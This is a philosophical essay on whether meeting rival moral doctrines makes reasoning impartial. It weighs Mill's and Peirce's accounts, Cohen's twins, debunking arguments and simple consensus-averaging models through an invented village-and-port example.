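# Does exposure to conflicting doctrines make moral reasoning impartial?

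## The argument from exposure and the argument from milieu

Moral reasoning is how people work out what they ought to do. It usually starts from a moral doctrine, a set of claims about right and wrong that a person usually takes over from parents, teachers and neighbours. Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the fact that doctrines conflict. According to the argument from exposure, a person who meets many rival doctrines and has to answer each of them will shed whatever in her own view was only local habit, and will end up impartial. According to the argument from milieu, her conclusions depend on her milieu, meaning the people, institutions and habits of thought among which she forms and tests her beliefs.

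An imaginary case helps distinguish the two arguments. A villager and a resident of a port city each have to divide a little spare money between relatives and strangers, and neither has enough to help everyone who needs it. Both grew up with the doctrine that relatives come first and strangers get what is left. The villager has met one rival doctrine, from a travelling preacher who taught that any hungry person has the same claim as a brother. The port resident has met twenty, from sailors, merchants, refugees and missionaries. The village is a provincial milieu and the port a cosmopolitan one, but both are cultures with their own habits.

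### The argument from exposure

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The reasoner meets many moral doctrines that are incompatible with hers and with one another.
2. The people who hold these doctrines, her challengers, object to her view, and she has to answer them.
3. She revises or drops whatever she cannot defend.
4. What she still believes at the end is therefore acceptable to every challenger.
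5. A view that every challenger can accept gives no doctrine an advantage, and so it is impartial.

In the port, a merchant asks the resident why a well-fed second cousin should come before a starving widow from another country. The resident has no good answer, so she drops that part of her doctrine. She keeps the part that puts her own children first because she thinks she can defend it.

The problem is the move from step 3 to step 4. She has defended her view to her own satisfaction, but the missionary who objected to it may still be unpersuaded. If she decides what counts as a defence, step 4 does not follow from step 3. It does follow if the challengers decide, but satisfying twenty of them may leave her with very little of her view, and perhaps with nothing definite enough to use in dividing a sum of money.

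Steps 1 to 3 come almost directly from the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a classic defence of free discussion. Mill argued that a person's judgement deserves confidence because he has listened to everything people could say against him, kept what was just in it, and worked out what was wrong with the rest. He must hear the opposing case from people who believe it and argue for it in earnest, not only from his own teachers, who supply the refutation with it. Where no such people exist, somebody has to invent their case for them, as the Catholic Church does when it appoints a "devil's advocate" to argue against a proposed saint.

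But Mill did not take steps 4 and 5. His careful reasoner has "taken up his position against all gainsayers", who may well continue to disagree. The reasoner earns a comparative right, to trust his own judgement above that of people who have not gone through the same process. Mill did expect fewer and fewer doctrines to remain in dispute as mankind improved. He also thought that rival doctrines commonly each hold part of the truth, so a good answer to a challenger will often adopt part of what the challenger believes.

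Mill admitted that free discussion does not cure sectarianism and often makes it worse, because partisans reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He thought debate benefits calm bystanders instead. This is awkward for the argument from exposure, because the challengers in step 2 are attacking the reasoner's own doctrine. She is therefore in the position where Mill expected debate to do the least good, unless she has the judicial temper that he counted among the rarest mental gifts.

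A modern version applies the argument to whole cultures rather than individuals. Drawing on Adam Smith's account of conscience, Kukathas (1994), in *Explaining Moral Variety*, suggested that contact among many traditions lets people compare more moral hypotheses and so might improve their chances of converging on universal standards. He presented this as the most optimistic view possible, cautioning that universal standards may cover only a small part of morality, perhaps just the rules of justice, and that interest often moves people more than argument does.

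### The argument from milieu

The opposing argument also has a source in Mill's chapter. Mill observed that most people rely on the authority of "the world", by which they mean the part of it they come in contact with: their party, sect, church or class. It does not trouble them that they came to rely on this world by accident, or that the same causes that made them Churchmen in London would have made them Buddhists or Confucians in Peking. Mill meant this as a reason for more discussion. One can take the point further than he did, because people also learn how to discuss from those around them.

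1. Which doctrines a reasoner meets, and in what form, depends on her milieu.
2. What she counts as a good answer to an objection depends on her milieu.
3. How readily she gives up a belief that she cannot defend depends on her milieu.
4. The view she ends with depends on these three things.
5. So reasoners in different milieus can answer every challenger they meet, with equal care, and still end with different views.
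6. So the view that each ends with only reflects her milieu, and the fact that it survived challenge is no sign that it is impartial.

The first premise is the easiest to grant. The twenty doctrines in the port came by ship, so they are mostly those of people who trade, flee or preach, and those of a herding people far inland are missing. Institutions also filter which doctrines people encounter. Mill's example was again the Catholic Church, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to refute them but kept the same books from the laity. Still, the contrast between village and port is a simplification. Kukathas, following T. S. Eliot, calls the idea of an uncontaminated village culture absurd, since cultures exist only in relation to others. He also gives a case in which contact changed a culture through something other than answering objections. When European settlers arrived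 in New Zealand, individual Maori gained the option of leaving their group, and Maori life became markedly less collective even before European religion and custom had a noticeable effect. An observer who saw only the result might wrongly attribute the change to argument.

Mill noted that medieval disputations trained students to state and rebut the opposing case, but he thought them incurably defective because their premises came from authority. A student could defeat every opponent without anyone questioning what they all took for granted. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Kukathas sets out to answer, extends this worry to rival traditions in general. He argues that they share some standards, including logic, but too few to settle their disagreements, and he denies that any standard of argument stands outside all traditions. Villagers may judge an answer to the preacher by whether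 it fits what their ancestors did, while people in the port may judge it by whether those who have to do business with each other can accept it.

Kukathas replies that decisive arguments seldom settle moral disputes anyway, and that traditions change gradually as their members deal with one another. Challengers can also appeal to a society's own standards. Many Muslims in England who wanted a ban on Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* appealed to the English blasphemy laws, which favoured Christians, and asked for consistency. That challenge had force without a neutral standard, but it depended on England already having a blasphemy law to extend.

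Readiness to doubt gets less attention than the other two, but it may matter as much. Mill described his contemporaries as less convinced that their opinions were true than that they would be lost without them. Such people can lose an argument and keep the belief. Suppose that in the village relatives are the only insurance against a failed harvest. Giving up "relatives first" would then be dangerous for the villager, whatever the preacher proves, while a port resident with wages and an almshouse nearby could be persuaded at less risk. People can also be too ready to doubt. Mill wrote that beliefs held without conviction tend to give way before the slightest semblance of an argument, and a port resident who changes her mind whenever a ship brings a new doctrine has not been reasoning better than the villager.

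### Impartial between doctrines, impartial between persons

Both arguments end with the word "impartial", which needs to be defined before anyone can say whether either argument succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* adopts the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, under which a person is impartial only in a certain respect and with regard to a certain group. She is impartial if her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. The entry's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among her children in the care she gives them and impartial among the candidates for the job, while being thoroughly partial to her own children over everybody else's.

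Moral reasoning can be impartial between the members of at least two groups, doctrines and persons. It is impartial between doctrines if it gives no doctrine an advantage for being the reasoner's own, and impartial between persons if it gives no one's interests extra weight because of who they are. Where the argument from exposure works, it establishes impartiality between doctrines, but readers easily assume that it also establishes impartiality between persons.

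Exposure to rival doctrines has not made the resident's reasoning impartial between people. Suppose that the holders of all twenty doctrines in the port disagree about gods, property and marriage, but agree that parents may feed their own children before they feed strangers. The resident answers every challenge scrupulously, but she keeps the permission to favour her children because nobody objects to it. Her conclusion is fully impartial between the doctrines, yet it gives her own children's interests extra weight because they are hers.

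A person can also be impartial between persons without being impartial between doctrines. In 1793 William Godwin argued that if fire threatened both Archbishop Fénelon, whose writing would benefit thousands, and a chambermaid, one ought to rescue the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were one's own wife or mother. "What magic is there", he asked, in the pronoun "my"? This is a severe form of impartiality between persons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not mean equal treatment, since the archbishop comes first because of what he contributes, and a chambermaid who would write the same book would have the same claim. A follower of Godwin who had never listened to an opponent would be impartial in this sense but wholly partial between doctrines.

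Repairing the argument by requiring impartiality between persons from the start would give one doctrine an advantage, because the doctrines dispute whether morality demands that kind of impartiality. Philosophers often build in this requirement when they identify the right answer with the verdict of an ideal observer, an imagined judge with full information and no bias. Partialists, whom the requirement would rule out, hold that some favouring of family, friends or country is admirable in itself, and many people would find a parent who regarded her child as one among millions more monstrous than saintly.

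Another consequence of Gert's definition helps the argument from milieu. Since impartiality is always with regard to some group, the port resident is impartial with regard to the twenty-one doctrines she knows, and the villager with regard to two. Neither is impartial between doctrines in general. Anyone who supposes otherwise, including a port resident, is guilty of parochialism, the mistake of treating the assumptions of one's own group as requirements of reason or morality.

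### What causes a belief and what supports it

The phrase "only reflects her milieu" in step 6 of the argument from milieu can be read as a claim about causation or about justification. On the causal reading, the reasoner holds the belief because of where she grew up, and would have held a different one if she had grown up elsewhere. On the justificatory reading, nothing supports the belief except that the people around her share it. Steps 1 to 5 give some reason to accept the causal claim, but the conclusion needs the claim about justification.

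Some causes of a belief are also good grounds for it. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) says he thinks a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers its name, Owen. The memory both explains and supports his belief. An upbringing is seldom such a direct ground, but it can connect a person to one. In *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, Coliva (2025) notes that many people believe Pythagoras's theorem, or that smoking causes cancer, because someone taught them so. They could not reproduce the proof or the medical evidence, but both exist, and their belief is rational. Coliva also applies Mill's example of the Churchman to morality, noting that the causes that make a man oppose slavery in present-day London would have made him support it in ancient Greece or Rome. Hardly anyone concludes from this that the case against slavery is no better than the case for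 it. In *The epistemology of enculturation*, Joshua White defends the more general claim that neither a culture's influence on a belief nor the believer's awareness of that influence is enough to make the belief irrational.

These examples show that we can't infer that a belief lacks support from what caused it, but they don't show that moral beliefs have support. There is no agreed expert on what a person owes to strangers, whereas everyone agrees on what would count as a proof of Pythagoras's theorem. Coliva herself holds that some inherited commitments lose their rational standing when a person realises that her reasons for them are circular or no stronger than the reasons for an incompatible alternative. For example, a villager may trust "relatives first" because the ancestors taught it, and trust the ancestors because the village does. On Coliva's view, his commitment loses its rational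 standing once he notices that this reasoning is circular.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) neutrally defines an irrelevant influence as anything that has influenced a belief without bearing on its truth. Every belief has such influences, so their presence alone cannot discredit it. Whether learning about a belief's origin should disturb the believer depends on whether she has good *independent* reason to think she is mistaken, meaning a reason that does not rest on the belief in question or on the arguments that led her to it.

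Vavova illustrates the test with an invented experiment. A woman watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell her that half of the participants saw subliminal cues that biased how they read the data, and that they cannot tell her which half she was in. She ought to lose confidence in her conclusion. She cannot argue that because pet therapy works, she must have been in the half that saw no cues.

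The philosopher G. A. Cohen faced a real case of this kind after choosing Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone and truths that depend on the world, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen considered the two schools equally good. Vavova reasons that if there is a fact about whether the distinction holds, one of two equally good schools was leading its students to a false view, and Cohen had no independent ground for thinking that school was Harvard.

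Philosophers disagree about what undermines a belief in such cases. Mogensen (2016) argues in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* that if a belief's dependence on background ever undermines it, disagreement is the reason. Vavova thinks the worry can arise without any dissent, as it would in a country whose dictator had brainwashed everyone. It could also arise at the port. If all twenty-one doctrines came from societies of parents, their agreement about favouring one's children might reflect a shared bias that no challenger on the quay would expose.

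Suppose the villager learns that he would have given more to strangers had he grown up in the port. If village and port are equally good places to learn about morality, he is in Cohen's position, and so is the port resident, who would have given less had she grown up in the village. A defender of the argument from exposure will say the port is better, because the resident has had to answer twenty challengers and the villager only one. That may be right, but the resident cannot establish it by pointing out how much fairer people in the port are to strangers. That would be the reply of the woman in the experiment. The resident needs evidence about the process that she could accept without first assuming that its results are correct, for instance that reasoners who start from opposed doctrines and answer many challengers reach the same conclusions more often than shared influences would explain.

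## How meeting rival beliefs unsettles one's own

The argument from exposure requires that a person who meets rival doctrines at some point start to doubt her own. The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), explained why she might. He described doubt as an irritation that people struggle to escape, and he called this struggle inquiry. It ends as soon as they reach a firm belief, whether true or false. Inquiry begins only with "a real and living doubt", so writing down a question is not enough. Peirce then compared four methods of settling belief, and in his account rival opinions undermine the first three.

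### Peirce's four methods

A person who uses what Peirce called the method of tenacity picks an answer, repeats it to himself and avoids whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies turned him against free trade. Peirce did not think he could call someone who uses this method irrational, since that person makes no claim to be rational. The method fails in practice because, unless he lives as a hermit, he will find that other people think differently, and in some saner moment it will occur to him that their opinions are as good as his own. Peirce attributed this thought to a social impulse too strong to suppress. Mill, who had noticed that debate often hardens partisans, would have limited this bold psychological prediction to calmer people.

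Under the method of authority, a state or a priesthood settles belief for the whole community. It teaches correct doctrine to the young, keeps everyone ignorant of reasons to think otherwise and terrifies dissenters into silence. Peirce thought this method far superior to tenacity, and perhaps the best there is for most of mankind. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and even in the most priest-ridden states a few people notice that other countries and ages have held very different doctrines, and that only the accident of their teaching and company led them to their own. They see no reason to rate their views above those of other nations and centuries, so they begin to doubt them. The villager could come to doubt his beliefs without losing an argument to the preacher, just by realising that the preacher's home town is full of people as sensible as his own neighbours.

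People who have given up both private stubbornness and official doctrine may turn to what Peirce called the a priori method. They talk freely, consider matters from different points of view and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason", which in Peirce's view means whatever they are inclined to believe. Plato, for example, found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that make harmonious chords. Kepler once preferred to derive the spheres from the regular solids.

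Of the four methods, this one is closest to the argument from exposure. Peirce conceded that the "shock of opinions" would quickly move people from private preferences to far more universal ones. But his example of a universal preference is the doctrine that people only act selfishly, which rests on no fact but which many have accepted as the only reasonable theory. People who have argued at length can therefore settle on a view because it appeals to all of them, and all be wrong.

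Peirce's main objection is that the a priori method makes inquiry resemble the development of taste, which is always partly a matter of fashion. Free discussion removes the effect of some accidents but magnifies the effect of others. In his moral example, a man free to choose between monogamy and polygamy consults only his conscience and concludes that polygamy is licentious. Then he learns that the chief obstacle to Christianity among the Hindus, whose culture Peirce ranked very high, has been their conviction that Christians treat women immorally. He can now see how much accident shaped his view of marriage, even though no government dictated it.

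In each of these cases, meeting other opinions weakens a belief without showing what should replace it. People doubt because they see no reason to rank their own view above the foreigner's, which is not a reason to adopt the foreigner's. The man who hears the Hindu objection has grounds to trust his conscience less about marriage, but no grounds yet for any other opinion about it. The port resident could go through twenty such shocks and end up with whatever opinions were fashionable in the port.

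### Whether ethics has an equivalent of Peirce's remedy

Peirce's remedy is the method of science, which makes belief depend on "some external permanency" that our thinking does not affect. This permanency must affect everyone, or be able to, so that all who inquire for long enough would reach the same conclusion. He added that science is the only one of the four methods that a person can follow wrongly. Someone who fixes belief by tenacity cannot misapply that method, because it calls for whatever he thinks is necessary to keep the belief.

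Ethics has a partial counterpart, because moral doctrines usually come with factual claims that people can check against experience. If the villager defends "relatives first" on the ground that strangers waste whatever they receive, he and the preacher can check whether they do. But suppose they agree on all such facts and still disagree about how much a stranger's hunger counts against a cousin's comfort. Moral realists hold that there is a fact about this too, whatever anyone thinks. Even if they are right, Peirce's remedy works only if that fact also affects inquirers in some regular way, so that those who get it wrong eventually find out. The parties to moral disputes do not agree on any procedure that would ensure this. Suffering affects everybody and does not depend on opinion, but it does not settle this dispute, because the villager already accepts that the stranger suffers and denies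 only that this suffering has the same claim on him as his cousin's.

Sher (2001), in *But I Could Be Wrong*, compares moral and empirical beliefs. He would have held different empirical beliefs too if he had grown up differently, but thoughtful, conscientious people who have simply weighed the evidence differently dispute very few of the ones he actually holds. Where they do, as they might over the causes of poverty that persists across generations, he thinks both sides should be diffident. His disagreement with a society that attributes disease to spirits is different, because its members lack his evidence about microorganisms or do not respond to it. He can see that his background is better for judging the question, and why. It is much harder to identify evidence that the villager or the port resident is missing.

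Peirce did not apply the lesson consistently. Near the end of the essay he asks his readers what they would say to a "reformed Mussulman" who hesitated to give up his old notions about the relations of the sexes. He expects them to reply that the man should fully embrace the new doctrine. Earlier in the essay, a foreign objection had put the Christian view of that subject in doubt.

### Cohen's twins

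Peirce's description of how people of a certain candour react to rival beliefs leaves open whether they are right to react that way. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen (2000) argued that they are. He imagined identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Roman Catholic. They meet at twenty and argue, but each has heard the other's arguments before and knows how to reply. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thought this should make it harder for them to keep their opposed convictions, although neither has heard a new argument. Most people have no twin, but he thought a plausible story about an imaginary one should disturb them just as much. Cohen grew up in a communist home in Montreal, and he admitted that his own egalitarianism would have been shaken by a twin from a moderate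 home who easily tolerated limited inequality.

He was not accusing the twins of holding their beliefs thoughtlessly. He specified that the beliefs had passed the test of reflection. His point was that upbringing explains the *difference* between them, since neither twin had better information or reflected on it better. The argument has three premises:

1. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival thing when you know that you lack good reason to do so.
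2. You lack good reason to do so when you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than another person's grounds for the rival belief.
3. Many people can readily come to see that they hold an inherited belief because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than other people's grounds for a rival belief.

It follows that many inherited beliefs are irrational, including many that hardly anyone regards that way. Cohen called this a paradox and was not sure the argument was sound. The argument does not threaten every inherited belief, since a man whose parents taught him that the earth is round can reasonably say that he has overwhelming grounds for believing it.

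Cohen's cases cause trouble for the argument from exposure because the people in them have already faced rival beliefs. Each twin has met a challenger and answered her, and Cohen had done the same. In his second year at Oxford he read an attack by W. V. Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He did not want Quine to be right, but he also did not want to believe anything just because he wanted to. So he worked hard at the arguments, read articles on both sides and decided Quine's were not good. He still could not believe it was an accident that Harvard's graduates disagreed.

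Cohen accepted that intelligent people come to disagree because each community gives its members a deeper case for its own view than outsiders ever hear. But this doesn't help the believer, who has every reason to think that the other side sees an equally deep case for the opposite view. Cohen's example of Oxford and Harvard also answers a tougher reply, that religious and political convictions are suspect anyway and rational people should drop them and keep to technical subjects. Philosophers at the two universities disagreed about a distinction that is about as technical as philosophy gets.

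The political philosopher Brian Barry objected with the example of two people who see the same play and disagree about how good it is. They may agree on its merits and faults and differ only over how much each matters. Both admit that their reasons are inconclusive, and it seems harsh to call either irrational. Cohen answered that they can comfortably keep their views if each thinks himself the better judge, but that it is odd to do so if both attribute the disagreement only to their different backgrounds. Barry's case is probably closer than Cohen's to most moral disagreement. The villager and the preacher both think that hunger and family matter, but they differ over how much weight to give each.

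Sher applies the problem to individual moral deliberation. A person with a sufficiently different upbringing would almost certainly have had very different moral beliefs and "very different habits of moral judgment", and other people do hold incompatible moral doctrines. Sher argues that these two facts together seriously challenge the authority of our moral judgments, though he also explores what he considers a promising response. The point about habits makes the problem harder, because if the villager's upbringing also gave him his sense of how much each consideration weighs, reviewing his reasons again will tend to produce the same result.

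The villager also has to make a decision, whereas Cohen's twins could suspend judgement about the authority of the Pope and wait. He has money to divide, and whether he gives it to his cousin, gives it to a stranger or keeps it, he will be acting as if some view were correct, even though Cohen's argument may show that he should be less confident.

### When the origin of a belief defeats it

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people in this position need not worry, because someone with good reasons for her belief can consider herself lucky that her upbringing inclined her towards it. Vavova replies that this would allow people to ignore even the most damning evidence about how they formed a belief. A woman who learns that someone hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that it is, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about which city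 is the capital.

Others appeal to permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational response. Members of a jury can disagree about a difficult case without any of them being irrational, and perhaps the same is true of Cohen and his Harvard contemporaries. Vavova answers that all but the most extreme permissivists still expect a person to meet her own standards of reasoning, and learning about an influence can give her reason to think that she has violated them. Permissivism would also weaken the argument from exposure, because if the villager and the port resident can both be fully rational and still disagree about strangers, then answering challengers rationally does not lead everyone to one view.

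Roger White tried to reduce the worry about irrelevant influences to disagreement. Vavova reports that White imagined a Harvard with no graduate students, where Cohen had good reason to think any students would have rejected the distinction. White agreed that this would undermine Cohen's belief because, in his view, it shows that able philosophers can make a persuasive case for either side, which is again a matter of disagreement. Vavova thinks disagreement and irrelevant influence are two kinds of evidence of error that often point to different errors. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably just miscalculated. Evidence of an irrelevant influence usually points to something more systematic, such as bias or indoctrination.

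White and Vavova also differ over how much a believer has to establish before she can dismiss the worry. One demanding rule would have her lose confidence unless she has independent reason to think she is not mistaken. White objects that this leads to general scepticism, because nobody can vouch for all her reasoning without using any of it. He concludes that people must sometimes rely on their own reasoning to endorse it. Vavova also rejects the rule, but she thinks White's conclusion gives up too much. She keeps the more modest principle behind her pet therapy case, that independent evidence of a mistake requires revision.

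The modest principle would let Cohen keep his belief in some circumstances. Suppose that Quine had been charismatic and A. J. Ayer, his Oxford counterpart, a bore. Cohen could then have reasoned that Harvard students were more likely to have been swayed by a teacher's charm. He could have reasoned this way even if he had learned about such effects in a psychology class that only Oxford offered, because what he learned there would not depend on the disputed distinction. The port resident could use the same kind of evidence. If she found that villagers punish anyone who contradicts an elder, while people in the port contradict each other without penalty, she would have a reason to trust the port's view without assuming anything about what strangers deserve.

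Vavova's principle is less useful to someone whose beliefs all depend on one another. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the disputed distinction. To assess himself independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes and would have nothing left to make the assessment with, so her principle does not require him to revise his beliefs. She intends this, because she wants to separate ordinary evidence of error from total scepticism. But the consequence is uncomfortable in ethics, because a person whose other beliefs all depend on a doctrine may have less reason to doubt it than a person who holds it as one opinion among many. If the villager's ideas about honesty, courage and good judgement all derive from loyalty to kin, for example, he can't assess whether he is a good judge of what people owe to strangers without relying on that loyalty.

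Even where the principle requires revision, it may not specify what to change. Vavova notes that people generally cannot correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them, and sometimes cannot correct for it at all. This is Peirce's difficulty again. Suppose the villager learns that his upbringing distorted his sense of what strangers deserve. Unless he also learns in which direction, he does not know whether to give them more or less.

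### Piper's dogmatist

People can also explain a challenge away without doubting their own beliefs. Piper (2008) analyses how they do this in her Kantian work *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. She calls something an "anomaly" if a person cannot fit it into her concepts or into her theory of the world or herself. Her playful example is a large, grey, shapeless thing that moos at a passer-by on West Broadway in New York. How often people meet anomalies depends partly on their curiosity and on how provincial or cosmopolitan their perspective is, which in turn depends on their background, environment and opportunities to learn. Piper thinks that people who choose to know less become easier to disturb, to the point where they feel threatened even by a Scotsman in a kilt.

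She describes three ways people preserve an appearance of consistency when something does not fit their beliefs. In denial, a person fails to register the thing. In dissociation, he registers it only as something outside the world he understands. In rationalisation, he stretches or trims a concept until it seems to cover the thing, emphasising the features that fit and playing down the rest. Suppose that the port resident has concluded, after years of dealing with twenty peoples, that every moral rule is really a bargain. A herder from far inland refuses to sell water to her and says that nobody may put a price on it. She might fail to take in what he said (denial), dismiss him as someone who cannot be reasoned with (dissociation), or decide that he is holding out for more money (rationalisation).

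Piper explains such manoeuvres by personal investment in a theory. A person who identifies with a theory gets pleasure or security from it, and losing it would make him anxious. Piper's dogmatist accepts that his own nature shapes his experience, and also believes that his experience confirms his theory. He congratulates himself on having a nature that lets him experience the world as it is. This is uncomfortably close to Dworkin's advice to count one's upbringing as a piece of luck. Piper's true sceptic also has a favourite theory, but holds it tentatively and responds to an anomaly with curiosity.

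Piper proposes a test to tell motivated denial from honest incomprehension. It compares the dogmatist with a third party who is "similarly equipped both culturally and cognitively" but has no personal investment in the theory. If the third party can make sense of something the dogmatist cannot, the dogmatist's denial is a way of protecting the theory. Piper points out that the test tracks motivated denial, not provinciality. Someone with the most cosmopolitan theory available may still fail because he is too invested in it to recognise what he encounters. The port resident fails if a neighbour with no stake in her theory can see at once that the herder means what he says. The villager might pass, despite having a far narrower theory, by simply believing the herder.

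Since the third party shares the dogmatist's culture, the test cannot expose a blind spot that belongs to the whole culture. If nobody in the port has the idea of a thing that no one may sell, the neighbour will be as baffled as the resident, and the resident will pass. A third party from another culture would not fix the test. If an inland herder understood the refusal and the resident did not, the resident might be too invested in her theory, or she might just never have come across the idea. The test can isolate motive only by holding culture constant, so passing it does not answer the argument from milieu.

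In the first volume of the same work, Piper suggests that marginalised people might see past a community's assumptions. In a chapter called *The Problem of Moral Justification*, she observes that people who change class, country or occupation regularly find that their values differ from those around them. They can reform themselves to suit the community, or try to reform the community to suit their values. Those who identify strongly with the community's norms tend to reform themselves, while marginalised agents "by definition have a greater capacity" to reform the community. She adds that without this capacity it is hard to see how social values could change.

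The words "by definition" limit what the claim can establish. If being marginal partly means not identifying with the community's norms, then marginal people are better able to resist those norms. It does not follow that people a society excludes for their poverty or origins usually have this capacity, since some of them may identify with its norms as strongly as anyone. Being able to keep a value the community rejects is also useful only if the value is worth keeping.

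Piper sets three conditions under which a marginalised person can recognise such a value as rational: he can explain causally how his experiences led to it, he can cite it as a reason for what he does, and the value and the experiences behind it are coherent. The community's approval is irrelevant to whether the value is rational, though Piper notes that a rational value need not be morally acceptable to anyone else. Her first condition contrasts with Cohen's view that discovering that upbringing explains a conviction is what first gives reason to doubt it. They differ because Cohen compares a believer's grounds with those of her rivals and Piper does not. A herder's daughter who moves to the port and keeps giving water away because she remembers a drought can meet all three of Piper's conditions, and so can the merchant next door who sells water because he remembers being poor.

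## When repeated challenge leads to agreement, and on what

Even if every challenge led people to revise their views, the argument from exposure would work only if they also ended up agreeing, and on something that favours nobody's doctrine. One way to check whether an agreement favours a doctrine is to imagine that the villager and the preacher had swapped views. If they would then have divided the money differently, the original result depended on who held which view, and one doctrine had an advantage unrelated to its merits.

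Simple models of challenge and revision make this check possible. In the models below, people disagree about what share of some spare money to reserve for relatives before dividing the rest equally among everyone in need, including relatives. A view of 1 means reserving all of it, and 0 means reserving none. The villager starts at 1 and the preacher at 0. All the numbers about the village and the port are invented for illustration.

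### Keeping only what every challenger accepts

On the most literal reading of the argument, the reasoner drops any rule that at least one challenger rejects. Suppose the port resident is considering five rules, and four of the port's doctrines, A to D, differ on which rules are acceptable.

| Rule | Reserved for relatives | Doctrines that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything | A, D |
| 2 | three quarters | A, B, D |
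| 3 | half | A, B, C |
| 4 | a quarter | B, C |
| 5 | nothing (equal shares) | C |

If she meets followers of A and B, she has rules 2 and 3 left. If she meets followers of B and C instead, she has rules 3 and 4. Meeting followers of A, B and C leaves only rule 3. The argument from exposure seems to have worked at this point, because all her challengers accept that rule and it would have been the same whichever of them held which doctrine. But if she then meets a follower of D, she has no rule left.

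A new challenger can remove rules from her list but never restore one, so more exposure can only shrink it. It shrinks to exactly one rule if the doctrines she has met happen to overlap on that rule alone and she happens to stop before meeting someone who rejects it. She could refuse to give up her last rule, but then which rule she kept would depend on the order of meetings. After meeting A, B and C, she would keep rule 3 when D challenged it, but after meeting A, B and D, she would keep rule 2 when C challenged it.

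She could also settle for the rule that the most doctrines accept. Rules 2 and 3 tie with three doctrines each. But if D's followers split over a point of ritual into two sects that still agree about money, Rule 2 would win four to three, although nobody would have changed their mind about cousins or strangers.

This procedure favours narrow doctrines. If C's followers stopped accepting rule 3, a reasoner who had met B and C would be left with only rule 4, so C's followers would have pulled her towards equal shares just by tolerating less. It is also doubtful that a challenger's refusal is enough reason to drop a rule. Levi (2012) holds in *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry* that disagreement alone is not sufficient ground for opening one's mind. A reasoner who drops rule 1 because B's followers reject it may have learned nothing about the rule except that they reject it.

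Where one rule survives, people may only be tolerating it. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, distinguish consensus, in which everyone adopts the outcome as their own view, from compromise, in which people accept it as the group's decision but privately keep their earlier views. Rule 3 reserves as little for relatives as A's followers can accept and as much as C's followers can. This might be a good way to keep the peace in the port, but the argument from exposure is about what the resident has reason to believe. For the doctrines to give her such a reason, they would need to overlap, and she would need a better reason than the shipping schedule for having met these doctrines and not others.

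### Moving part of the way

People seldom treat an objection as a veto. More often they move some distance towards the person who made it. DeGroot (1974), a statistician, modelled a group whose members do this again and again. Each member divides a total weight of 1 among everyone in the group, including herself, according to how much she trusts their judgement. She replaces her view with the weighted average of all the views, hears what everyone now thinks, and averages again with the same weights. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and xⱼ(t) is j's view in round t, then

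xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t).

Suppose the villager gives a weight of 0.9 to his own view and 0.1 to the preacher's, while the preacher gives 0.7 to his own and 0.3 to the villager's. After one round, the share of the money that the villager would reserve for relatives has moved from 1 to 0.9, and the preacher's share has moved from 0 to 0.3. After two rounds they are at 0.84 and 0.48. The gap shrinks by two fifths each round, and after ten rounds they agree on a share very close to 0.75.

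If the two men exchange weights, so that the villager keeps 0.7 for himself and the preacher keeps 0.9, they agree again, but at 0.25. The doctrines are the same and neither man has heard a new argument. With two people, the villager's share in the final view is the weight the preacher gives him divided by the sum of the weights they give each other, which in the original case is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. The less weight the villager gives the preacher, the closer the final view is to his own. If he gave the preacher a weight of only 0.01, they would settle at about 0.97, and if he gave the preacher none, the preacher would eventually adopt his view completely.

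An obvious remedy is for everyone to give their own opinion and other people's equal weight. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* supports this with a comparison to ethics, where the mere fact that an action is mine cannot affect its moral status. In the same way, the mere fact that an opinion is mine rather than an equally good judge's cannot affect whether it is rational. Equal weighting works with two people, and the villager and the preacher meet at 0.5. It often fails in larger groups because people do not all talk to each other.

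Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain why. The final view is an average of the opening views, weighted by each person's influence. Everyone who listens to a person adds to her influence, in proportion to their own influence and the share of attention they give her. The final view can therefore favour one person's opening view even when nobody favours their own. Suppose a merchant talks to four people who don't talk to one another, and all five give equal weight to each view they hear, including their own. The merchant's opening view then makes up 5/13 of the final one, about 38 per cent, and each of the others' makes up 2/13, about 15 per cent.

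Golub and Jackson also worked out when a group like this would be right. They assumed that there is a true answer and that people's initial views differ from it by independent errors that average zero. As such groups grow, their final view approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. How quickly a group agrees does not affect whether it is right. The assumption about errors is strong. The 2014 lecture *Is Rational Disagreement Possible?* gives the example of Americans, who systematically overestimate how much of the budget goes to foreign aid, so averaging their guesses would not correct the mistake. Averaging would also not correct a parental bias that all the port's doctrines shared.

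Some groups never agree. Two people who each adopt the other's view entirely will swap views for ever. According to Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, the rough condition for agreement is that somebody gives weight to her own view and everyone else heeds her, directly or through a chain of other people.

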